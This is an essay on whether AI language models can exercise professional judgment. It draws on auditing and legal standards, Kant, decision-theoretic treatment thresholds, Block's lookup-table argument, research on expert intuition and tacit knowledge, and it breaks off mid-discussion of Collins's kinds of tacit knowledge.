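# What it would take to establish that an AI system exercises professional judgment

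## What professional judgment is

Professional judgment is the ability to decide what to do in a particular case when rules and evidence leave the answer open, while keeping to a profession's aims and duties. Doctors use it when they choose treatments, lawyers when they advise clients, and auditors when they decide whether they have seen enough of a company's books. Whether an AI system can have it has become a practical question because people now bring medical and legal problems to language models and often get good answers. Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and usually on graded feedback, to produce text. A good answer from one may come from weighing the case or from pattern retrieval, which means matching the case to stored cases or phrasings without regard to whether the differences matter.

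Most of the evidence on whether AI systems exercise professional judgment comes from tests. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the tasks are vignettes, short written cases from medicine or law. Graders mark open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of points that they award or withhold. Whether these tests can measure judgment depends on what judgment is, a question the professions had to settle for their own members long before anyone asked it about software.

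### Two cases where the rules run out

A man of 58 had a clot in a deep vein of the leg and has taken an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting, for six months. So far his doctor has had little to decide. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a wide consensus, based on randomised trials, that such patients should take the drug for at least three and perhaps six months unless something obvious, such as active bleeding, rules it out. After that, the risk of another clot falls considerably, and the case for continuing depends on how that risk compares with the risk of a serious bleed. Many guidelines class a patient's risk of a new clot within five years as high if it is above 30%, intermediate if it is 15%, and low if it is 3% or less. Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how these cut-offs were calculated. Suppose this man's risk is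 about 15%, he works as a roofer, and he saw his father die of a bleed in the brain.

The legal case is also invented. A woman and her brother own a company in equal shares, and he runs it. Their agreement requires him to deliver yearly accounts by a fixed date; if he misses it, she may buy him out at a low price. This year he was nine days late. He was also late in two earlier years, and she let it pass, so a court might hold that she has given up the right to insist on the date. Her lawyer thinks she would probably win. But the largest customers deal with the brother personally, and their mother is still alive. She asks whether to send the buyout notice.

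The doctor and the lawyer could look up nearly everything they need to know about clots and contracts in a good reference library. They could not look up how much the roofing matters, or whether the legal advice should take the mother into account. Someone has to decide which facts count, work out what the possible outcomes are worth to this patient or client, and then recommend something.

### Definitions in official use

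Auditors have the fullest official definition. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines professional judgment as the application of relevant training, knowledge and experience, within auditing, accounting and ethical standards, to reach "informed decisions" about what to do in a particular audit. The standard requires judgment on matters such as how large an error must be before it matters to readers of the accounts, and whether to gather more evidence. It treats risk assessment as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. *Documentation of significant professional judgements*, published by the English accountants' institute, ICAEW, compares the auditor to a doctor choosing a treatment, since both need training and practical experience.

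American labour law needs a definition of professional work because federal rules on minimum wages and overtime exempt "learned professionals". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Learned professionals* (2011), their work requires "the consistent exercise of discretion and judgment", as distinct from routine mental, manual, mechanical or physical work. They use advanced knowledge to analyse, interpret or draw deductions from varying facts. Certified public accountants and executive chefs generally qualify, while bookkeepers and cooks who mostly do routine work do not.

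For lawyers, the key requirement of professional judgment is independence. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, reproduced in American Inns of Court's *The Lawyer as Advisor on "Other Considerations"*, requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". The lawyer may bring in moral, economic, social and political factors as well as law. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) record that Missouri adopted the rule with a comment that clients are entitled to an honest assessment, even when it involves facts they would prefer not to confront.

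These texts have different purposes, but they agree that judgment is about particular circumstances and that it requires specialised knowledge but is distinct from it. The auditing and legal texts add that professional judgment is constrained by duties. An auditor who approves a client's accounts as a favour, or a lawyer who tells clients what they hope to hear, has made a decision but has not exercised professional judgment.

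The definitions are awkward to apply to a machine because they depend on the person's history. IFAC says the distinguishing feature of an auditor's judgment is that it comes from someone whose training and experience have built the necessary competence. Read literally, that would rule out any AI system without examining a single decision. The labour rule is more useful here. It treats a degree as the best initial evidence that an employee meets the requirement on advanced knowledge, but allows for the occasional lawyer who never went to law school but has substantially the same knowledge and does substantially the same work. The degree is therefore only evidence of the required knowledge, and neither the lack of a credential nor a passed examination can prove whether an AI system has judgment.

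The auditing standard also contains a test of judgment. An evaluator asks whether the decision applies the principles competently and fits the facts the auditor knew up to the date of the report. An auditor may therefore judge well but be wrong because a skilled forger deceived them, or judge badly but be right by luck. Any fair test of an AI system has to allow for both possibilities.

### Kant's regress of rules

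The classic argument that better rules cannot fully replace judgment is in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant distinguishes understanding, the faculty of rules, from judgment, the faculty of deciding whether something falls under a given rule. If a teacher gave students general instructions for applying rules, those instructions would themselves be rules, and the students would need judgment to apply them. Any further instructions would raise the same problem, so at some point a person must apply a rule without having a rule for how to do it.

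The lawyer with the late accounts is in this position. Under one rule, a party who tolerates lateness may lose the right to object to it, so the lawyer has to decide whether two earlier years of lateness amount to toleration. A court could add that the lateness must have gone without protest, but the lawyer would then have to decide whether a grumpy remark at a family lunch was a protest.

Kant's own examples are a physician, a judge and a ruler. Each may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, but still stumble in applying them. Kant gives two possible causes. The person may lack the natural power of judgment, so that he understands the general rule but cannot tell whether a concrete case comes under it. Or he may have had too little training through examples and actual practice. Kant makes this argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, where he calls judgment "a peculiar talent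 which can be practised only, and cannot be taught" (in Norman Kemp Smith's translation). Examples sharpen judgment, and Kant calls them its "go-cart", the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. But he also warns that examples seldom fit the rule exactly, and that they accustom people to using rules as formulas instead of principles.

The regress shows that no set of stated rules can contain complete instructions for its own use, so knowing the rules is not enough to establish judgment. A physician who recites a guideline perfectly has not yet shown any ability to tell which patients it fits, and the same goes for a language model. Kant concluded more than this, but the regress does not show that the ability to apply rules is inborn, and he already concedes in his second explanation of the stumbling physician that some of it comes from practice. Nor does the regress show that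 a machine could not have this ability. A computer runs its program without looking up a further rule about how to run it, so the regress stops in a physical process, as it presumably does in a human brain. Kant's worry about examples may be more relevant to language models, since they learn from an enormous number of examples and could have picked up formulas.

Practising lawyers describe something similar. In *Decoding and deploying legal judgment*, an essay on how law firms should evaluate AI, Furlong describes a junior whose draft is heavily corrected against criteria nobody had mentioned, only to find that the next partner uses different ones. He writes that ten partners assessing the same work would produce ten assessments, many overlapping and a few in sharp disagreement. He concludes that such a firm has no standard, which seems too strong, because the overlap rules out a lot of bad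 work. Still, if experienced lawyers disagree like this, agreement with any one of them cannot be the test of judgment, for a junior or for an AI system. Furlong also says that judgment develops through exposure to varied cases, decisions under uncertainty, feedback from seniors, and reflection. This is much closer to Kant's "practice" than to his natural gift. It also includes recognising patterns, so skill at recognising patterns is no evidence against judgment.

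### Judgment and prediction

People also confuse judgment with forecasting. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) distinguishes the two, starting from the standard model of a decision under uncertainty. A person chooses an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal that changes how likely the person should think each state is, and the best action has the highest average payoff under those revised probabilities.

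Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" to mean the process of working out the payoffs of a decision, which textbook decision theory takes as known. In their example, a bank has to decide whether to approve a credit-card transaction. It would approve the transaction if it knew it was honest and refuse it if it knew it was fraudulent. When the bank is unsure, it needs to know not only the probability of fraud but also how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Working that out takes time and effort.

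In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out better or worse, depending on which of two states holds. If, before any judgment, the risky action looks equally promising in both states and on average no better than the safe one, a perfect forecast of the state is useless because it would not change the choice. The forecast becomes valuable once the decision-maker has worked out that the risky action is better than the safe one in one state and worse in the other. If the risky action is better in both, the forecast is again unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements as long as the two states do not look very different in advance. Each then makes the other more useful, so a fall in the cost of prediction need not make judgment obsolete.

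They define prediction broadly, as using known information to generate new information. Diagnosing a patient's disease from the symptoms counts, and so does estimating how a court will rule. Much of what people admire in doctors and lawyers is therefore prediction in this sense. The woman with the late brother may hear from her lawyer that she has a 70% chance of winning, but she still won't know whether to send the notice until she has worked out what she would lose by winning.

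Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only humans can do the judging, because AI had no way, beyond some rudimentary experiments, to infer what people value. They did not test this premise of their 2017 model, and it is weak now that developers train language models on people's ratings of answers, which give crude information about what people value. The distinction does not depend on the premise. It separates two things that an AI system might do well or badly, and leaves open which of them it can do.

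### The treatment threshold

Medicine has a formula in which the two parts are easy to see. Pauker and Kassirer published it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has some disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of needed treatment, that is, how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. Let H be the harm of needless treatment, meaning how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had it. On average, treating gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

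p > H / (H + B)

and the right-hand side is the threshold. If B is 9 and H is 1, it comes to 1/10, so the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. Raise H to 3 and it becomes 3/12, or 25%.

If a patient has a 15% probability of disease and H is 1, treatment gains 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and loses 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the doctor should treat. If H is 3, the gain is still 1.35 but the loss is 2.55, so the doctor should not treat. The decision changes even though the prediction stays the same. A system that predicted the 15% perfectly would still have to value the gains and losses of treatment to reach a decision, and a test that scored only the prediction would not measure how well it did so.

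Thresholds vary this much in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts treating malaria with giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Malaria can kill quickly, and clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable, whereas they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

H and B also depend on the patient, not only on the drug. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against the harms of the disease. They also show that the original formula does not fit cases like that of the man with the clot. The "disease" his doctor wants to predict is a new clot, which is also the outcome the drug should prevent, so the formula would count the same event twice. Under their alternative, treatment continues if the risk of a new clot exceeds a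 threshold, which is the risk of harm from the drug multiplied by the patient's weighting and divided by the share of clots the drug prevents. If, for example, the risk of a serious bleed were 4% and the drug prevented 80% of clots, the threshold would be 5% for a patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally. It would be 15% for a man who minds a bleed three times as much as a clot, perhaps because of what happened to his father. At a clot risk of 10%, the first patient should continue treatment and the second should stop.

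This is also a modern example of Kant's regress. Nothing in the 1980 formula shows that it is unsuitable for recurrent clots, so someone had to notice that it was.

There is some evidence that doctors reason in roughly this way. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians, six vignettes about a clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. In the lung-clot vignettes, the probability of disease stayed at 50% while the ratio of benefit to harm changed. Fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the model predicts. A version of the model that mixes calculation with intuition and anticipated regret fit best. But the sample was small, and the researchers supplied the figures for benefit and harm, and at the start even told participants the threshold above which they should treat. The survey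 therefore shows doctors responding to stakes they were given, and is much weaker evidence about whether they would have worked out those stakes unaided. Vignettes that supply the stakes to an AI system have the same limitation.

### Five marks of judgment

The payoff account is narrower than what the professions mean by judgment because it starts only after someone has identified the options and the rules that apply to them. Together, the payoff account, the official definitions and Kant's argument give five marks that an observer could look for in a doctor, a lawyer or an AI system.

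1. Seeing what matters in a case. The doctor picks out the roofing from a page of notes, and the lawyer picks out the two earlier years. IFAC warns auditors against the corresponding failures, which are overlooking unusual circumstances and generalising too far from what they have observed.

2. Weighing incomplete evidence, and updating on it. Most audit evidence is, in IFAC's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive", and auditors must stay alert to evidence that contradicts what they already have. Weighing covers the stakes as well as the probabilities, as the treatment threshold shows.

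3. Recognising when a rule should not be followed. The auditing standard allows a departure from a requirement in exceptional circumstances, typically where a prescribed procedure would not achieve its aim in the audit at hand. The auditor must then reach the same aim by another route. Ignoring a rule because it is inconvenient does not qualify.

4. Knowing when to ask, defer or refuse. Pauker and Kassirer's full model has two thresholds, with a zone between them in which the doctor should order a test before deciding. Auditors consult colleagues on contentious matters, and if they cannot get enough assurance, and a qualified opinion would not be sufficient, they must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. In GAO's *Professional Judgment*, part of the US government's auditing standards, judgment includes considering whether the team itself knows enough for the job.

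5. Giving reasons and answering for the decision. An auditor must leave a record from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the work could understand the significant judgments. IFAC adds that nobody may invoke professional judgment to justify a decision that the facts and evidence do not otherwise support. An AI system can plainly produce reasons on request; whether they are the reasons it acted on, and whether anything short of a person or an institution can answer for a decision, are harder matters.

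## Pattern retrieval in people and in machines

An answer can show several of these marks and still come from a store of earlier answers. The usual objection to crediting a language model with judgment is that it only matches patterns. "Matching patterns" can mean at least four things, and good doctors and lawyers do some of them every day.

### Four kinds of pattern matching

In an invented case, a man of 61 arrives at an emergency department, sweating and in severe chest pain. The electrical tracing of his heart could fit a heart attack, in which a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart, and a drug that dissolves clots might save him. But he describes the pain as tearing, it reached full strength at once, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. These findings suggest a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. If the aorta is torn,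 the same drug could make him bleed to death. The right answer is to scan the aorta before deciding whether to give the drug.

The simplest way to answer the vignette correctly is to remember the answer. If the vignette comes from a published question bank, a student or a language model may have memorised both the text and its solution, and may need only the opening line to give the solution.

Without an exact copy, a respondent can match the man to the most similar stored case and give the answer that went with it. He resembles a great many heart-attack patients in his age, sweating and tracing, but he also resembles a few patients with a torn aorta in the blood pressure in his arms. *Respects for Similarity*, a paper on the psychology of similarity, cites an argument by Murphy and Medin that two objects have no single degree of similarity, because the weight of each feature varies with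 the context and the task. Anyone who matches the man to the right earlier patient has therefore already given more weight to the blood pressure in his arms than to his sweating, which is some of the judgment that the case calls for.

A respondent can also reach the right answer through a surface cue that happens to go with it. If exam writers nearly always use the word "tearing" for this condition, a respondent can learn to answer "aorta" whenever the word appears. This rule fails for a patient who has the condition but says it feels as if someone is standing on his chest, and for one who doesn't have it but felt something tear in his shoulder while lifting a sofa.

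Finally, the respondent may apply an abstract structure in which two conditions look alike, the treatment for one can kill a patient who has the other, and a quick test tells them apart, so the doctor should test before treating. The same structure applies to cases that look nothing like the man with chest pain. For example, a woman who suddenly cannot speak may have a clot or a bleed in the brain. The clot-dissolving drug can help with a clot but is disastrous with a bleed, so doctors scan her head first.

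A respondent can reach the same correct answer by recalling a stored answer, following surface cues, matching the nearest known case, or applying an abstract structure, so one correct answer cannot show which method the respondent used. Pattern retrieval here means answering without considering whether the differences between cases matter. It includes recalling stored answers and following surface cues, as well as nearest-case matching when the weights are crude. Applying an abstract structure is also a way of recognising a pattern, but it does not count as pattern retrieval in this sense.

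### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case of stored answers to argue against a view inspired by Alan Turing's test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. On this view, being intelligent in conversation is nothing more than having the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

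1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many sentences in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite.
2. In some of these conversations, one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team with enough time could list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say at each point.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. After the judge's next sentence it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on.
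4. For an hour, this machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed. It therefore has the capacity that the definition asks for.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any wit in its replies to the programmers.

If the premises hold, no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

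The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Block supports it with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Nobody who knew this would think Jones a genius. But Block writes that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than borrowed, just as a person's is, whatever their parents contributed.

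The obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block calculated that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour-long conversation holds a hundred of them, the table would have to list 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because a definition of intelligence fails if something unintelligent could conceivably satisfy it.

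Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logic but asks what a test can establish about machines that could actually exist. He assumes that the universe can hold at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits of information, a generous upper limit. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table must store, so the table exceeds this limit once the conversation reaches roughly 670 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the limit. English carries about one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

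The judge also has to rule out luck. If a respondent can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in over three-quarters of 1,000 conversations drawn at random is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>, by Shieber's formula. Passing such a test would not logically prove a general capacity, but nobody holds surgeons to a stricter statistical standard.

Language models are also too small to be pure lookup tables. In *The Mimicry Trap*, a defence of taking machine intelligence seriously, Gilestro uses the example of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. It takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its training text took up between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than that text, so it cannot simply contain it.

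But Shieber's reply depends on drawing conversations at random from all the possible ones, and professional exams do not work that way. A thousand fixed questions with their answers would fit easily on a phone, and Gilestro accepts that models do memorise particular test items. Block also described a simpler machine to which Shieber's calculation does not apply. It would have a fairly small store of conversations plus a bag of tricks, and would be designed to do only as well as most people. A language model that had memorised the common vignettes, picked up some surface cues and acquired a little general competence would be similar. Block's argument therefore still matters in practice, because a score on a fixed set of questions does not show how a system reached its answers, and how it reached them affects what it will do with the next patient.

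### Experts who recognise

If recognition ruled out judgment, many human experts would have no judgment either. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. From the interviews, the researchers reconstructed 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised the situation as typical of its kind and knew what to do, usually in under a minute. Officers compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of the 156 points.

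When a situation was unusual, they checked what recognition had suggested. One officer had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a road sign. He imagined fitting the standard harness, saw that it would strain her back, and rejected it. He considered and rejected a rescue strap in the same way. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and sent for it within a minute of arriving. The woman was so slight that she slipped through the belt, but luckily a crew below caught her.

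Another officer was directing water at what seemed to be the source of a house fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a mismatch, which he could recognise because he knew how heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

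The study relied on officers' memories of dramatic events and had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. It is good evidence that experienced commanders seldom feel they are choosing between options. But it did not examine whether the decisions were correct, so it cannot show how often the first option that comes to mind is a good one.

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which general practitioners and residents, who are doctors in specialist training, diagnosed skin disorders. The doctors did better on a new case if they had earlier seen a similar one in the same setting. Seeing a dissimilar case of the same disease helped less. Being reminded of the disease therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit, especially since the multiple-choice options always included the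 correct diagnosis. The effect persisted after a two-week delay and was about the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing.

Remembering a similar patient helps with a diagnosis if that patient had the same disease, but presumably misleads if the disease was different. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts made a significant proportion of their mistakes on slides that residents found relatively easy. This makes sense if experts sometimes confuse a patient with a similar one from the past, but would be strange if expertise consisted in mastering complex rules.

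Matching to past patients is only part of diagnosis, though. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that similarity to a particular earlier case contributed about 30% in the dermatology studies. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that both matching and analysis contribute to diagnosis. Medical students who had not begun clinical training improved by relying on similarity, and residents improved by analysing the features.

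Experts may also differ from novices in which patterns they recognise. In the classic study, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), people sorted physics problems into groups. According to the summary in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012), novices sorted by surface features, such as whether the problem had a slope or a pendulum, and experts sorted by deep structure, such as whether the solution used the conservation of energy. An expert may therefore pair two problems that look different because both are solved using the conservation of energy, while a novice pairs problems that look alike.

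A lawyer considering the late accounts might do something similar. A beginner would look for other cases about late accounts, while an experienced lawyer would look for cases in which someone tolerated a breach and later objected to it, even if the breach concerned rent or coal deliveries.

The experiment behind this famous result is less solid than its fame suggests. *Interpreting Card-sorting data with categorization graphs* (2011) reports an attempt to replicate it and notes that the original experiment's design and methods of analysis are not clear. The contrast between surface and structure still usefully describes two ways of sorting, whatever the size of the gap between experts and novices.

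### Routine and adaptive expertise

Some experts recognise familiar problems very well but can do little with unfamiliar ones. The distinction between routine and adaptive expertise goes back to Hatano and Inagaki's *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984). According to the website Global Cognition, routine experts solve problems consistently with procedures they have used many times, whereas adaptive experts can also invent new procedures. Hatano's *Becoming an Expert in Mental Abacus Operation* (1988) treats calculation on an imagined abacus as routine expertise. A person can become extraordinarily fast at it, but the problems stay the same in kind.

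The officer who reached for the ladder belt was being adaptive, even though his belt did not hold. On an ordinary call he would have used the standard harness, and an observer could not have told him apart from a colleague who knew only the standard procedures. A high score on a test made up of typical cases may show routine expertise, which is valuable and is what most patients and clients need most days, but it does not show what the person or system will do when the usual procedure does not fit.

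### When intuition deserves trust

In their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein, of the firefighter study, had spent much of his on the successes of experts. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and they derive from it two conditions for trusting intuition.

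For a person's intuition to be reliable, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues to what is going on or what will happen next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions when they spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. The infection produces early signs, and the nurse finds out within days whether the baby was ill. Someone picking individual shares fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.

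Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and tested these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands and spread the infection to the patients he examined.

Kahneman and Klein also report a review by James Shanteau of where experience produces skill. It found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are typical. An auditor may be good with "hard" data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Professionals also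 can't easily tell which of their intuitions to trust, because a wrong one can feel as certain as a right one.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions should therefore be applied to tasks rather than whole professions. Recognising a common rash probably meets both, at least where patients come back if the treatment fails. Deciding whether the roofer should stay on his anticoagulant meets them poorly, because a bleed or a new clot may come years later or never, and a patient who does well on the drug might have done just as well without it. Advising on the buyout meets them even less well, because the lawyer will see the outcome of only one course of action. The conditions bear mainly on the predictive part of a decision, since even perfect feedback about outcomes would not settle how much a quarrel with a brother ought to count.

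The conditions should apply to machines too, since they concern what there is to learn and whether the learner had a chance to learn it. A language model can take in more case reports than any doctor could read. But when its feedback is people's ratings of its answers, that feedback reflects what the raters liked, and the raters usually do not know what happened to the patient. Where a task gives doctors no reliable way to learn, training on text written by doctors is unlikely to fully make up for this.

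### Double standards

Block noticed that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one because its style is human. His example of the latter is a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program found the word "father" and produced a stock reply, such as asking what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

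Today's language models are far more capable than that program, but the weakness it exposed was in people. A letter of advice in confident legal prose looks like the work of someone who has thought about the client. Among human professionals, it is often reasonable to infer that it is, because learning to write such a letter used to take years of practice, during which the writer also learned some law. A system trained on text may acquire the prose and the competence to different degrees.

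The opposite mistake is to hold a machine to a standard that human experts fail. Gilestro uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated picture of human performance. Kahneman and Klein give plenty of evidence against that picture. In one study they describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models probably did better because they lacked the clinicians' inconsistency. Anyone who dismisses a language model for answering the same case differently on two occasions would have to dismiss many clinicians too.

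Gilestro proposes asking sceptics what evidence would change their minds. Sceptics should name a measurable criterion that would count equally for a human or an animal, and fix it before seeing the results. These demands are sensible, and believers should likewise say in advance which failures would count against a system.

Gilestro is less convincing in treating it as a warning sign when critics hold training data against a machine but not education against a human. The point is fair about learning in general, but exam boards disqualify students who have seen the questions beforehand, so a critic who objects that a model has seen particular test questions is applying the same standard to the model. Gilestro allows that such an objection can be valid in a particular instance, and these instances may be common for published exams.

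### Where retrieval and judgment come apart

Judgment can draw on retrieval. The officer in the burning house remembered earlier fires, and his judgment was largely a matter of noticing that this one did not fit the pattern. To test whether a respondent can do the same, an evaluator needs a case that looks familiar but differs in a feature that matters.

The man with chest pain can serve as an example. In an ordinary heart-attack vignette, the stored answer is to give the clot-dissolving drug. If the only added detail is that his blood pressure is much lower in one arm, the answer should change to scanning first. If the vignette then adds that a scan has found the aorta intact, that particular reason for withholding the drug is gone. In the torn-aorta case, changing only the word "tearing" to "crushing" should leave the answer the same. Someone relying on a stored answer will tend to miss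 the first change, and someone relying on the word "tearing" will wrongly change their answer after the last.

Researchers have tested language models on altered cases like these. Doctors should be tested on them too, since the skin studies suggest that resemblance to an earlier patient's face or rash can sometimes determine a new patient's diagnosis.

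## Tacit knowledge and whether text can carry it

The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house did not know what was wrong, so he could not have written it down. Philosophers and sociologists call knowledge tacit when people use it but have not put it into words, or cannot. If professional judgment depends on such knowledge, a language model that learned mostly from writing may have missed much of it.

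### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the 1960s with the slogan "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. He also gave the example of a cyclist who starts to tip over at an angle α and recovers by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Cyclists make this correction without knowing the formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work in the field, notes that the slogan is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can put all of this knowledge into words at once, or that some of it can never be put into words.

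In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. One of his arguments is a regress much like Kant's. If people always had to consider a proposition intelligently before they could act intelligently, they would have to consider another proposition before that one, and could never begin. Ryle also argued that no set of truths would be enough to make a stupid player clever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the point with a swimming lesson. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way he could swim too. The pupil now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Some philosophers reply that knowing how is still knowledge of a proposition, but grasped in a practical way that the pupil lacks. Their critics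 find this practical grasp obscure, but both sides accept that hearing the sentence is not enough.

Ryle's point is a strong objection to learning to swim from a book, but a weaker one to learning to advise from a book, because much professional work consists of words. A lawyer's letter of advice is an instance of advising, not just a description of it. An archive of such letters records what lawyers do as well as what they say about it, so a system that learns from the archive learns partly from examples of the work itself.

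Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought the obstacle was the lack of a body. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages in acquiring a skill. A novice driver follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver has to choose what to pay attention to, and feels responsible when the choice goes badly. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, while an expert eases off the pedal without having to decide. The expert no longer relies on rules, but on a fine sense of which situations call for which response.

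Dreyfus thought artificial neural networks, the kind of software now used to build language models, were a fairly good model of this process, since they too learn responses without storing rules. But he argued that any two situations are alike in countless ways, and that a network can acquire human skills only if it responds to the same similarities humans do. He thought people manage this because they share a brain structure, their bodies lead them to meet things in roughly the same order, and roughly the same outcomes satisfy them. He considered the odds "overwhelming" against a network without a body doing the same.

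This prediction has held up poorly for language. People with bodies wrote the text that models learn from, and that text records at great length which things people treat as alike, so a model can learn many of these similarities from it. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for manual work. A midwife feeling for a baby's position uses knowledge that her notes hardly contain. Dreyfus also thought that learners stagnate unless they accept risk and feel their mistakes, but this is a claim about how people become experts, and it leaves open whether another kind of learner could become expert in a different way.

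### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks earlier writers failed to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge that usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. He calls them relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or not realising what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins's main example comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone. The design included a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put something so heavy on the bench. The wire to the top electrode then had to be long, and the laser would not work. Scientists who had spent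 time with a successful group copied its layout, in which the capacitor hung upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire short and so reduced its inductance, its tendency to resist sudden changes in current. The inventor of the layout may well have had inductance in mind, but many of those who copied it did not know why it worked. Once physicists understood the reason, they could write it down.

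*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that builders who did not know the length of the wire mattered had no knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise, and had only made a good copy. That seems fair for the individual builders. But if so, the example shows that a group can pass on something useful without its members understanding it, so a machine that copied good practice closely enough might receive it too.

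Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collins thinks scientists can in principle make it explicit, and a robot with fast reactions might balance on a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula.

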